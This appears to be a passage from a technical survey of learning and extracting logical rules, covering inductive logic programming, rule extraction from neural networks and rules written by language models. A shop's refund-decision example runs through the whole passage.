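Cropper and Cerna compared Reducer with Popper on 449 tasks, including visual puzzles, game rules and film data, with a limit of 60 minutes per task. Reducer was significantly slower on 4 tasks and significantly faster on 96. On those 96 it saved 28 minutes on average, and the true saving is larger because Popper often ran out of time. The 99% reduction reported in the abstract describes the best cases. In one, learning the legal moves of the eight puzzle, both systems found fully accurate rules, but Reducer proved its answer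 optimal in 12 seconds and Popper had not done so after an hour. The checks took 2% of the learning time on average, but 80% on one task.

### Language models that supply the predicates

Experts have traditionally written the language bias, but Yang and colleagues use language models instead. One model proposes predicates and limits from a few samples of text, and another criticises the proposal, for up to five rounds. A third model translates every sample into facts, from which MaxSynth learns the rules.

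The experiments used two invented tasks. In the easy one, the system had to learn which shoes suit a business occasion. In the harder one, based on the game Zendo, it had to learn rules about coloured pieces that touch or share positions. Each dataset had 100 samples, with two hidden rules and 10% of the training labels flipped at random.

On Zendo the combination was right in 76.7% to 81.3% of test cases, depending on which of four language models it used. One method that relied on language models to propose and refine the rules scored between 46.7% and 73.3%, and another between 46.7% and 60.0%. On the shoes, the second method scored 95.0% to 98.3% with three of the models but failed completely with the fourth, while the combination scored about 88%. The test sets had only 20 samples each, in three runs, so small differences mean little. More importantly, the combination's accuracy hardly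 depended on the choice of language model.

Sometimes the missing predicate describes a pattern that no single recorded fact contains. In *ADVENT*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can invent such predicates. They used nine types of poker hand and disguised each hand as a train, with cards as carriages, so that the models wouldn't recognise the game. The ILP system Aleph, a descendant of Progol, learned none of the nine concepts when it had only the basic predicates and the cards were in no fixed order.

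When a language model invented extra predicates, such as one for two carriages with the same shape, Aleph found exactly the right rule in 58% of trials, averaged over seven models. The success rate rose to 73% when the model criticised its own predicates, and to 80% when the logic programming language Prolog ran the predicates on examples and the model received the results. The 80% rate was partly due to keeping useful predicates from one concept to the next. Without them, the average was 67%.

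At the refund desk, a language model might read the customers' messages and propose `in_hospital` as a predicate. The learner could then find an exception for the customer who was late because she spent a month in hospital. But a clerk or a language model must then fill in that field for every new request, and using the model loses much of the speed gained, as with Trooskens and colleagues' invoices.

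Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *RuAG*, also let a language model set up the search, but they look for rules with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. The language model removes conditions that seem irrelevant and may suggest further conclusions worth finding rules for. The search then builds a rule one condition at a time, and its reward is the rule's quality on the data, for example its precision. To choose the next condition *j*, it maximises

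*X̄<sub>j</sub>* + *C* × √(2 ln *N* / *N<sub>j</sub>*),

where *X̄<sub>j</sub>* is the average reward after choosing *j* so far, *N* is the number of visits to the current partial rule, *N<sub>j</sub>* is the number of times the search chose *j* there, and *C* is a constant. The second term favours conditions that the search has rarely tried. Unlike Reducer, this search offers no proof that it has found the best rule.

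Zhang and colleagues translate the rules into English and put them into a language model's prompt. This raised GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, from 46.9% to 60.4% for identifying relations between people and places in news documents, and from 60.1% to 92.6% for detecting faults in computer logs. In a cooperative treasure hunt, GPT-4 won no games without the rules and 70% with them, compared with 90% for a policy that used handwritten rules. A longer search wasn't always better. The search had found 13 relation rules after 50 rounds, all correct, and 23 after 1,000 rounds, one of them wrong. The rules still need a model to apply them. They come from labelled data, but the same search would work with a source's decisions as labels.

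### Language models in place of the search

Language models can also propose hypotheses while a logic program tests them. Gandarela de Souza and colleagues compared five language models with Popper on 105 artificial datasets. They varied how the hidden rules depended on each other, from simple chains to networks with alternative and recursive rules, and set noise, missing data and unrecorded facts together at 10%, 20% or 30%. Each model had up to four attempts, and after each one Prolog reported which examples the model had got wrong.

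The largest models were competitive with Popper, especially on noisier data. But none of them beat it at every noise level on the chains, the least complex category, which suggests that following many linked predicates is harder for them than handling more complex structures. Noise hurt them too, and on one category of branching rules, GPT-4o's F1 score fell from 0.75 at the lowest noise level to 0.22 at the highest. More attempts didn't reliably help, and overall performance didn't improve significantly after the third.

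Those models are now old. Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026), in *ALBI*, replaced Popper's generator with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6. The model proposes three hypotheses at a time and Prolog tests them. All three models solved all 30 tasks, as Popper did:

| System | Average rounds | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Popper | 6.8 | 82 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.7 | 334 seconds |
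| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5 | 398 seconds |
| GPT 5.4 Pro | 1.4 | 1,632 seconds |

A predicate name such as `parent` reveals much about the rule, so Benterki and colleagues repeated the test with meaningless names. The models again solved every task, in 1.9 to 2.6 rounds on average. This result is much stronger than the earlier one, but the tasks contained no noise and came from Popper's own public test suite. A task also counted as solved if the hypothesis fitted the given examples, which doesn't show that it was right about new ones.

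Replacing Popper's generator with a language model also loses the generator's guarantee, because a language model doesn't work through the possible hypotheses systematically. It doesn't keep strictly to the language bias either. For example, GPT 5.4 Pro shortened many of its programs by using Prolog list notation that the tasks' bias didn't declare.

In *Hypothesis Frontier* (2026), a language model proposes formulas, and an exact symbolic search repairs and simplifies them. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) trains a neural network on millions of artificial formulas so that it can read a new set of examples and output a rule directly.

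All these systems receive their examples ready-made. The benchmark *OdysseyArena* (2026) instead requires models to discover the hidden rules of an environment by acting in it. The best models succeeded almost every time when the prompt contained the rules, but did much worse when they had to work them out. A shop that wants a model to choose which requests to investigate needs one that can discover rules this way.

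### Many rules fit the same examples

The six refund requests don't determine the exact time limit. The model approved a refund for an opened, working item after 10 days and refused one after 45, so any limit from 10 to 44 days fits. The 30-day limit came from whoever defined `late`. If that person had chosen 14 days, the learner would have returned an equally short rule that fitted all six requests but would wrongly refuse a refund for an item bought 20 days ago.

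More examples narrow the choice of rules but seldom leave only one. Cropper and Cerna found that Reducer's rules were significantly more accurate than Popper's on new cases in 6 of the 449 tasks and significantly less accurate in 5. They explain that several hypotheses can tie for the lowest cost on the training examples, and the two systems may return different ones.

Negative examples matter most. One of Benterki and colleagues' tasks, which had no negative examples, was to learn the rules of a standard analysis of which memory locations a program's pointers may refer to. Popper returned rules that exploited coincidences in the data and would fail on larger programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the textbook rules on its first attempt, presumably because its training made them the natural guess. GPT 5.4 Pro also had a correct rule, but when the system prompted it for a shorter version, it produced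 a wrong one that still passed every test. The examples fit both right and wrong rules, so the result depended on a preference for short rules in Popper and in the shortening step, and for familiar rules in Gemini.

When the labels come from a model, the shop can ask for more labels. It can send the model a request about an opened, working item bought 27 days ago, then keep halving the range of days that could contain the limit. If the model applies one fixed limit, six such requests are enough to find it. This works because the candidate rules predict different labels for those requests. If the vocabulary has no predicate for a hospital stay, the candidates can't differ in how they treat one, so the search gives the shop no reason to ask about it.

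## Rules read out of a trained network

An inductive learner uses only the source's answers, so it can miss a condition that none of its examples tests. If the source is a neural network, people can also inspect its weights, which may reveal such a condition even if their sample contains no faulty item.

The refund model is too large for most of these methods. Suppose the shop trains a small network to imitate the model's decisions, like the student in distillation. The small network's inputs are features such as `opened`, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

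### Three kinds of extraction

The standard classification comes from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. It sorts methods on five dimensions, including the form of the rules and the cost of the extraction. The best-known dimension is how far a method looks into the network, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues define its three classes:

- Decompositional methods find a rule for each unit inside the network and then combine these into rules that link inputs to outputs. A unit is the network's smallest working part. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the sum.
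- Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box. They feed it inputs, record its answers and write rules that reproduce them.
- Eclectic methods examine the units but write rules that go directly from inputs to outputs.

A decompositional method needs access to the weights and usually works only for certain kinds of unit. A pedagogical method, like an inductive learner, needs only answers, so it also works on a language model that the shop rents from another company.

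### A unit with three inputs

Suppose the small network refuses a refund when one particular unit is active. The unit has a weight of 2 for `opened`, 2 for `late` and −3 for `defective`, and its threshold is 3. It is active when

2 × `opened` + 2 × `late` − 3 × `defective` > 3.

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, describe a way to turn such a unit into rules, which they call the subset method. It begins with the positive weights and looks for combinations that exceed the threshold. `opened` alone gives 2 and `late` alone gives 2, so neither is enough, but together they give 4. The method then looks for negative weights that could cancel this result. `defective` would lower the sum from 4 to 1, so the rule has to exclude it:

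```
refuse(A) :- opened(A), late(A), not defective(A).
```

This is the rule the shop failed to get by compiling request 17. The condition about faults comes from the weight of −3, so extracting the rule doesn't require an example of a faulty item. Training the network did require such examples, because nothing else would have driven that weight to −3.

Searching the subsets of a unit's inputs for rules becomes unmanageable when the unit has many inputs. Three inputs have 8 subsets, but 20 have more than a million. The resulting list of rules can be almost as unmanageable as the search. Suppose a unit has 20 inputs with a weight of 1 each and a threshold of 9.5. Any 10 active inputs are enough to activate it, and there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 from 20. Each is a separate rule, and none makes another redundant. With a 21st input, the number rises to 352,716.

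Towell and Shavlik limited how many rules their version of the subset method could find. It produced about 300 rules for each of two problems from molecular biology, and they note that reproducing the networks more accurately would usually have taken many more rules.

### M-of-N rules

The 184,756 rules are together equivalent to one condition, that at least 10 of the 20 inputs must be on. Towell and Shavlik noticed that the subset method's output often hid patterns like this, so they designed a method that looks for rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions hold". Such a rule joins its conditions with "and" when M equals N, and with "or" when M equals 1.

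Suppose another unit in the shop's network picks out requests that a clerk should check. Its weights are 2.1 for a missing receipt, 1.9 for `late`, 2.0 for `opened` and 0.1 for payment by card, and its threshold is 3. The method has six steps:

1. Group inputs with similar weights. The weights 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 form one group, and 0.1 stays on its own.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group, which is 2.0 for the large group.
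3. Remove groups that don't affect whether the unit is active. The large group can contribute 0, 2, 4 or 6, and adding 0.1 never moves the total across 3, so payment by card goes.
4. Retrain the thresholds while keeping the weights fixed, because the earlier steps may have changed when the unit is active. Here the threshold can stay at 3.
5. Write down what remains as a rule. The unit is active if 2.0 times the number of true conditions is more than 3.
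6. Simplify the rule where possible. A clerk should check the request if at least 2 of the 3 conditions hold.

Step 3 can introduce errors. If the unit had 11 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1, together they could raise a total of 2 to 3.1 and activate it. But the method also removes any group that made no difference to any training example. If no training request had enough of the weak inputs switched on, the rule will omit all 11 and be wrong about a later request that does. Towell and Shavlik accept that extracted rules will differ from the network in ways they can't control, mostly because small weights add up.

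The method assumes that every unit is either almost fully on or almost fully off, and that training doesn't change what a unit stands for. The second assumption matters because Towell and Shavlik's networks started out as written rules. A program translated the rules into units and links, and training on examples then adjusted the weights, so each internal unit already had a name before the method extracted its corrected rule. In an ordinary network, an extracted rule may be that unit 7 is active if 3 of 5 conditions hold, and somebody still has to find out what unit 7 represents.

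On the molecular biology problems, the extracted rules classified new examples about as accurately as the networks did. They were also at least as accurate as the output of methods that revised the written rules directly.

### Growing a tree from queries

Craven and Shavlik (1995) introduced TREPAN, the best-known pedagogical method, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN produces a decision tree, a series of tests in which each result determines the next test. Every path from the top of the tree to a decision is a rule. In his doctoral thesis, Craven (1996) treats rule extraction as inductive learning.

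Ordinary tree learners run out of examples as the tree grows. With the shares assumed earlier, only 200 of the shop's 1,000 requests reach the branch for late, opened items, and the 10 for faulty items could easily look like noise. TREPAN can generate new requests that meet a branch's conditions and have the network label them. If it generates 4,000 requests for late, opened items with the same share of faults, about 200 will be for faulty items. The network will approve those 200, so the learner has good reason to test for `defective` next.

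TREPAN also has to choose which branch to extend first. For each branch, it multiplies the share of cases that reach the end of the branch by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree, and it extends the branch with the highest result. If 40% of requests reach one branch and the tree disagrees with the network on 5% of them, extending that branch can fix at most 2% of all requests. A branch that receives 10% of requests, with disagreement on 30% of them, accounts for 3%, so TREPAN extends it first. Someone who wants a tree small enough to read can therefore stop early and still have dealt with the largest disagreements.

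Craven and Shavlik report that the trees had high fidelity and that the method scales well to large networks and to problems with many inputs. The shop could use the method directly on the refund model, but at 4 seconds per request, labelling 4,000 requests for a single branch would take almost four and a half hours. The generated requests must also be realistic. If the generator produces unrealistic combinations of features, such as an item bought yesterday that has already been repaired twice, the tree will grow branches for cases that never occur.

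### A rule list that always agrees with the network

TREPAN's trees only approximate the network. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) describes a decompositional method whose full list of rules gives the same answer as the network for every possible input. The method requires each input variable to have a fixed set of categories, so the shop would first have to sort `days` into ranges such as 0 to 30 and over 30.

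Earlier decompositional methods, like Towell and Shavlik's, treated each unit as either on or off. The most common type of unit today, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For each unit, NN2Rules therefore keeps a list of conditions and a formula for the unit's output under each one. It works forward through the network, combining the conditions and formulas of one layer to get those of the next.

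Lal and Mithal illustrate this with a network that predicts whether a tomato is ripe. It has two internal units:

*n*<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(4 × red + yellow + small + 2 × medium + 2 × big − 5)

*n*<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(3 × red + 2 × yellow + 2 × small + 3 × medium + 3 × big − 5)

The network predicts "ripe" if *n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub> − 1 is positive. Every tomato has exactly one colour and one size, which leaves three situations:

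| Tomato | *n*<sub>1</sub> | *n*<sub>2</sub> | *n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub> − 1 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, medium or big | 1 | 1 | 1 | ripe |
| red, small | 0 | 0 | −1 | not ripe |
| yellow, any size | 0 | 0 | −1 | not ripe |

The rule is that a tomato is ripe if it is red and either medium or big. There are only six kinds of tomato, so one could try them all. With more inputs, the list of results soon becomes too long to read, even if a computer can still produce it. One of Lal and Mithal's four test datasets, which uses US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, has 108,864 possible combinations of inputs.

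The networks in these tests were tiny, with two internal layers of 6 and 3 units, but the full lists were still long. Lal and Mithal therefore also made a shortened list for each dataset, keeping only rules whose conditions held for at least one training case. The full lists have a fidelity of 100% by construction. The shortened lists do not:

| Dataset | Rules in full list | Rules in shortened list | Fidelity of shortened list | Its fidelity where the network was wrong |
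|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraceptive use | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Car acceptability | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

On the income data, dropping 96% of the rules changed fewer than 1% of the answers, because most rules described people who rarely appear in the data. On the car data, dropping 19 of 182 rules changed 5.5% of the answers.

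The last column matters to anyone who wants to find the network's mistakes. These tasks have only two possible answers, so when the network is wrong, a list that disagrees with it must be right. On the cars, the shortened list corrected nearly half of the network's errors, or about 1.8% of all test cases. But it gave wrong answers in about 3.7% of cases where the network was right, and its accuracy was 94.2%, against the network's 96.2%. Anyone using the shortened list to look for the network's faults would miss nearly half of them and find others that the network doesn't have.

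The full lists are long partly because NN2Rules always considers the features in the same order. This makes it much faster to combine rules, but it can also split one broad rule into several narrow ones.

### Automata from networks that read sequences

A rule list suits a refund form with a fixed number of fields. Other inputs are sequences of any length, such as the characters in an email address. Recurrent neural networks read such sequences one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers, called the state, after each symbol. A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but it has a finite number of states and a table that gives the next state for each pair of current state and symbol. Some states accept the sequence if it ends there, and the others reject it.

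Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an automaton from a teacher that can answer whether a particular sequence belongs to the language (the set of acceptable sequences) and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is incorrect, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a sequence that the automaton misclassifies.

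The first kind of question is easy to answer by running the trained network on the sequence. The second kind is hard because there are infinitely many sequences to check. Weiss and colleagues built a second, rougher automaton by dividing the network's possible internal states into regions and treating each region as one state of the automaton. They started with a single region that covered every internal state.

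Weiss and colleagues then compared the rough automaton with L\*'s proposal. If the two disagreed on a sequence, they ran the network on it. If L\*'s proposal was wrong, the sequence became a counterexample and L\* revised the proposal. If the rough automaton was wrong, they split one of its regions. The process ended when the two automata agreed or the time ran out. They point out that the network could still differ from both automata when the process ended, but they guarantee that every state in L\*'s automaton is backed by a sequence that the network classified. This guarantee matters in the dispute over whether extracted automata reflect the network or the observer's way of dividing up its states.

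The method worked well on simple languages. On seven standard test languages whose automata have at most five states, it recovered the correct automaton from each network in under 2 seconds. In 54 tests with randomly generated languages, it recovered the exact language 36 times within 30 seconds. An older method, which divided the range of each number in the network's state into equal intervals beforehand, often produced automata with more than 60,000 states and didn't finish in 1,000 seconds.

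An automaton with a fixed number of states cannot fully capture balanced parentheses, because checking that every bracket is closed requires counting the open ones, and it can only count up to a fixed limit. Each automaton that L\* proposed was correct up to some depth of nesting, and each counterexample extended that depth by one level. After several rounds, the method found a sequence with unbalanced brackets that the network accepted, although the network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training examples correctly.

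Another network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no errors on 40,000 training examples or 2,000 test examples. The extraction found within seconds that the network accepted `25.net`, which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no such error in 400 seconds. But Weiss and colleagues couldn't extract a usable automaton. After 178 seconds L\* proposed one with 134 states that did hardly better than chance on the training examples. They suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small automaton. The counterexamples from the failed extraction were still real errors that the ordinary tests had missed.

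### Programs from a network's internal states

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) extracts Python programs from trained networks. Its system, MIPS, trains the smallest recurrent network that can do a task perfectly, then simplifies the network's weights without changing its behaviour. If the internal states that occur as the network runs form tight clusters, MIPS tries to match each cluster to a combination of bits (zeros and ones), and if they lie on a regular grid, it matches them to whole numbers. MIPS then writes the network's behaviour as a lookup table and searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce it.

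For adding two binary numbers, the internal states formed four clusters, which correspond to two bits. One is the digit to write down and the other is the carry. With clearer variable names, the core of the program that MIPS extracted is:

```
digit = carry ^ x ^ y
carry = carry + x + y > 1
```

The sign `^` gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and both lines use the old value of the carry. The program adds the way people do on paper, and MIPS found it without any examples of code. Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to prove that it adds all binary numbers correctly.

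The simplification step makes the extracted program easier to read. One network had learned to add the last five numbers in a list. The program first extracted from it was full of constants such as 198 and −187. After simplification, the program stored the last five numbers and added them.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 when given example inputs and outputs and three attempts. MIPS alone solved 13 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and 19 were solved by neither. MIPS handled sums, differences and most tasks about whether a number of bits was odd or even. It failed on running minimums and maximums, addition in bases 3 to 7, and balanced parentheses.

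Michaud and colleagues describe two main causes of failure. Sometimes the states almost formed a grid, but noise put a few wrong numbers into the lookup table, so no short formula fitted it. In other cases, such as finding which of two digits occurs most often, the network stored a continuous quantity, so there were no clusters to find. The extraction succeeded only about half the time, even though the researchers had limited it to easier tasks by dropping every one that a network couldn't learn with 100% accuracy.

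### Rules for parts of a language model

Of the 89 methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed in 2023, most suit networks with few layers. Language models are transformers, a type of network with many layers, and research on them has so far concentrated on individual parts. One such part is the attention head. For each word in a text, a head decides how much weight to give to each word it can see, then passes on a weighted mixture of information from them. (Strictly, it works with tokens.)

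Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, extracted rules from all the heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, first split each head's output into features, which are patterns that are active in some texts and not in others. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading texts that activate it strongly. Friedman and colleagues instead used the weights to work out what switches it on or off, and found three types of rule:

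- A skip-gram rule activates a feature when one pattern follows another at any distance. Their illustration is that a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely.
- An absence rule suppresses the feature when a certain pattern is present, as "Montreal" followed by "speaks" would do for "English".
- A counting rule depends on how often a pattern occurs. One feature was more active when the word "games" appeared several times.

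Absence rules arise because a head has a fixed amount of attention to distribute. Suppose a text mentions only Vancouver, which gets all the attention and contributes +1 to the "English" feature. If the text also mentions Montreal, which gets 73% of the attention and has a value of −1, the total becomes 0.27 − 0.73 = −0.46 and the feature stays off.

Such conditions are hard to find by reading examples, because texts that activate a feature seldom contain the pattern that suppresses it. One feature in GPT-2 small seemed to respond to the ends of web addresses, but the word "twitter" earlier in the text suppressed it. To test such rules, Friedman and colleagues added a suppressing word to the beginning of texts. The features became less active, and more copies of the word reduced their activity further. Their figures for the share of features with a suppressing pattern vary from over a quarter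 to a majority.

About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, but the rules were less accurate in later layers. The test was also fairly easy, because the rules only had to distinguish the texts that activated a feature most strongly from texts that didn't activate it at all. A good score means only that the rules predict when a feature is active, not what the model will answer.

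In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) describe attention heads with Python programs. They recorded where each head attended in simple children's stories, gave a summary to Claude Sonnet 4, a language model made by Anthropic, and had it write a program that predicts the same pattern from the text alone. They did this for all 1,664 heads in four models, the largest being Llama-3B, with about 3 billion weights. Using Claude Sonnet 4 cost about $150.

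A program's score is the sum of the smaller of the real and predicted attention weights for each pair of words, divided by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives 80% of its attention to one word and 20% to another, and the program gives everything to the first, the score is 0.8 / 1.2, or 67%. The best program in the whole collection for each head scored an average of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. For nearly every head in GPT-2 and TinyLlama, the best program was one that the language model had written for a different head.

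A program can replace the part of the network it describes, which a description in words can't do. Hayes and colleagues replaced the heads' attention patterns with the programs' output, starting with the heads whose programs matched them best. Replacing a quarter of the heads increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. The models' scores on question-answering tests didn't fall significantly until the programs had replaced 30% to 40% of the heads.

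Many heads do very little, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that the programs capture what the heads do. When Hayes and colleagues switched the same heads off instead, question-answering performance was almost the same as with the programs until about half of the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama had been replaced. Many of the heads replaced first probably just direct their attention to the first word, where it has little effect. Once the replacement reached heads that mattered, the programs did better than switching the heads off, so they do capture something. Programs of the wrong type did far more damage than no program, raising perplexity more than tenfold when they replaced only 5% to 10% of the heads.

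The programs also replace only the part of each head that determines which tokens it attends to. The model's own weights still determine what information the head passes on and what later layers do with it.

### How large a network can become rules

So far, extracted rules have matched a network completely only on a very small scale. NN2Rules achieved this for networks with 9 internal units, and MIPS extracted exact programs for tasks that needed at most 81 numbers in the network's state. Size alone isn't the obstacle, since Weiss et al. extracted accurate automata from networks with 500 units per layer, though those networks had learned very simple languages. Friedman et al. and Hayes et al. describe individual features and heads in transformers with up to 3 billion weights. None of this work turns a whole language model, or even one of its refund decisions, into a set of rules.

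The shop can avoid the problem by extracting rules from its small network, but those rules describe the small network, not the refund model. If the small network agrees with the model on 97% of requests, a complete rule list also agrees with the model on 97%. A shortened list that agrees with the small network on 95% of requests could agree with the model on as few as 92%.

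## Rules written by a language model

A shop can ask a language model to write down the rule behind its refund decisions, which nobody can yet read from the model's weights. The model's account of its own decisions may be wrong, like any of its written reasoning, so the rule is only a guess at one that might work. Most of the work in systems that use such guesses therefore goes into testing them.

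### Propose, test and patch

Most of these systems use some version of the same loop:

1. The model receives a description of the task and some examples with their answers, and proposes rules. The answers may come from people or from a model already doing the job.
2. A program runs the rules on the examples and groups the failures by type.
3. The model sees some failures of each type and writes a patch, which may add, change or delete rules.
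4. The program runs the patched rules on held-out cases, which the model has not seen, and rejects the patch if the results get worse.

Suppose the refund model proposes R, and the shop has 1,000 past requests with correct decisions. The shop shows the model 800 and holds out 200. R wrongly refuses ten of the 1,000, all for faulty items, and about eight of those will be among the 800. The model could patch R by adding an exception either for faulty items or for those eight order numbers. Both patches correct the failures among the 800, but only the first corrects those in the held-out set.

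Kovács and colleagues built RuleChef around this loop. RuleChef keeps a patch if the held-out F1 score doesn't fall or if precision improves. The list of order numbers would pass, because it changes nothing on the held-out cases. But when learning ends, RuleChef tests the rule set without each rule in turn and deletes the rules whose absence doesn't lower the held-out score. This step deletes the order numbers if they form a separate rule.

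The same step can remove a good rule. The 200 held-out requests have about an 11% chance of including none of the ten faulty items. A separate rule that approves refunds for faulty items then looks as useless as the list of order numbers, and RuleChef drops it too. A clerk's correction wouldn't help, because RuleChef puts every correction in the training set, where the model can learn from it, rather than in the held-out set.

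### RuleChef on court decisions

Kovács and colleagues mainly tested RuleChef on decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, where it had to find personal information for removal. The language model Kimi K2.6 wrote the rules from 1,000 short passages, with 20% held out. The rules were regular expressions, patterns that a program matches against text. One pattern looks for "no." followed by two groups of digits separated by a slash, and labels the match as a case number.

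The rules did better than prompting the same model on dates, quantities and codes, which have regular formats. On names, places and other types defined by meaning, the rules were more precise than the model but missed more, and the model did better overall.

A set of 22 rules found 71.9% of the personal information in 127 complete decisions, with a precision of 73.8%. A neural network trained for the task found 91.9%, with a precision of 83.6%. A missed name can expose somebody, so the rules alone would be a poor choice for this job.

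Kovács and colleagues also added the parts of the loop one at a time:

| Version | F1, regular formats | F1, other types | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes rules once | 74.2 | 7.4 | 31 |
| Patches, no held-out check | 63.2 | 38.2 | 38 |
| Patches with held-out check | 83.5 | 44.4 | 36 |
| Coordinator added, 3 rounds | 80.9 | 35.9 | 21 |
| Coordinator added, 8 rounds | 81.7 | 47.8 | 9 |

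Without the held-out check, patching made the rules for regular formats worse, because the model wrote patterns that fitted the failures it had seen. Adding the check raised the score on those formats by 20 points. The coordinator is a language model that reads the scores after each round and directs the next patch. It also criticises individual rules and merges or removes redundant ones. Its main benefit here was a much shorter list of rules. These are single runs, and repeated runs varied by about 3 points even on regular formats, so small differences in the table mean little.

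Held-out passages are a weak test of a rule that rarely applies. One rule for quantities matched only two held-out passages and was right both times, but it also matched case numbers such as 1432/03. The F1 score for quantities on the test passages was 5.7. A person then added one sentence telling the model never to treat such numbers as quantities, and the score rose to 35.6 after one round of repair.

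RuleChef's discount for small samples is meant for such rules. It uses a cautious estimate of precision, the Wilson lower bound, which at 95% confidence is only 34% for a rule that was right 2 times out of 2. The discount helps only if another rule competes for the same passage, so it doesn't correct the quantity rule's mistake if no other rule matches 1432/03.

### Learning from a model at work

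RuleChef can also learn without labelled examples. In observation mode, it records the requests a working model receives and the answers the model gives, infers the task, and writes rules that reproduce the answers. It then uses the rules to answer the requests they match and sends the rest to the model. An operator can set the minimum precision a rule needs to handle requests.

Kovács and colleagues tried this on the same 200 bank queries on which they had tested rules learned from labelled examples (last row):

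| Training data | Rules | Queries covered | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 observed calls | 14 | 20.5% | 92.7% |
| 25 observed calls | 24 | 42.5% | 95.3% |
| 50 observed calls | 40 | 49.5% | 96.0% |
| Labelled examples | 126 | 62.5% | 97.6% |

After 50 calls, the rules could replace the model for nearly half the queries. But their F1 score on the whole test was 63.6, compared with 98.0 for the model, because they couldn't categorize the remaining queries.

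Observation mode would suit the refund desk, which already has a model answering requests. But once R takes over late returns of opened items, the model no longer receives them. If the shop then changes its instructions to the model, for example by extending the limit to 60 days, no new observation will contradict R. The shop would have to keep sending some of R's cases to the model as well.

### Adding rules to a logic program

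RuleChef's patterns work mostly independently, but in a logic program one rule's conclusion can be another rule's condition, so a new rule can break old ones. *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch, 2026) uses language models to extend answer-set programs, a type of logic program. These programs consist of clauses like those in this report, including clauses with `not`, and constraints that rule out certain combinations. A solver searches for sets of conclusions that fit all the rules, and a program can have one such set, several or none.

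The programs answer questions about images. Neural networks first turn the image and the question into facts, and 56 to 72 handwritten rules then derive the answer. One question is how many stations lie between two others in a drawing of an invented metro network.

Eiter and colleagues started with programs that answered every question correctly when given correct facts. They deleted every rule that mentioned a particular predicate, such as the one for the shortest path, and had a language model write replacements. For each question the damaged program got wrong, the model proposed several sets of rules. If a proposal contained a syntax error, the model received the solver's error message and tried again. If a proposal gave the wrong answer, the model received that answer and the correct one.

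A proposal then had to pass a regression test, in which the extended program still had to answer the earlier examples correctly. This test caught a rule that worked for its own example but made the program answer both yes and no to an earlier question. The solver also caught more obvious mistakes. In one case, the model had to write a rule that checks whether an object has a given attribute, and it added the condition that the object must be burnt.

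The models used between two and six examples on average. The table gives the average accuracy of the repaired programs:

| Model | Photographs | Geometric shapes | Metro maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.9% | 100% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 99.2% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 99.5% | 98.0% | 88.5% |
| Mistral Large | 99.0% | 98.7% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 94.1% | 86.8% |

The metro maps were harder because they need recursive rules, such as one that makes a station reachable if a neighbouring station is reachable. The lower scores in that column are also inflated. Llama 3 produced no usable rules for most of the metro predicates, and in those cases Eiter and colleagues counted the accuracy of the damaged program, which could still answer every question that didn't involve the missing predicate.

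Restoring deleted rules may also be easier than writing new ones, because the programs come from published systems and the models may have seen similar code. Eiter and colleagues therefore invented four predicates, including one for an object that is between two others. GPT-4o's rules were right in every test case for three of the predicates and in about 97% of cases for the fourth.

### Pruning without loss

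The models often wrote redundant rules. For one predicate about geometric shapes, GPT-4o produced 8.8 of them on average. To prune these, Eiter and colleagues take out one rule at a time, run the program on a sample of up to 1,000 examples, and mark the rule as redundant if the results stay the same. For one predicate in the photograph questions, the pruned program still answered all of the distillation data correctly, which had supplied the examples for writing the rules.

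The published procedure tests each rule separately but removes all the marked rules together, so it can remove rules the program needs. Suppose the refund model writes R twice, once with `days(A, D), D > 30` and once with `late(A)`. Removing either version alone changes nothing, because the other still applies to the same requests. The procedure therefore marks and removes both, and the program no longer refuses any requests. Removing each redundant rule before testing the next would prevent this.

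Even then, "without loss" applies only to the sample, as with RuleChef's final check.

### Counting the length of rules and failures

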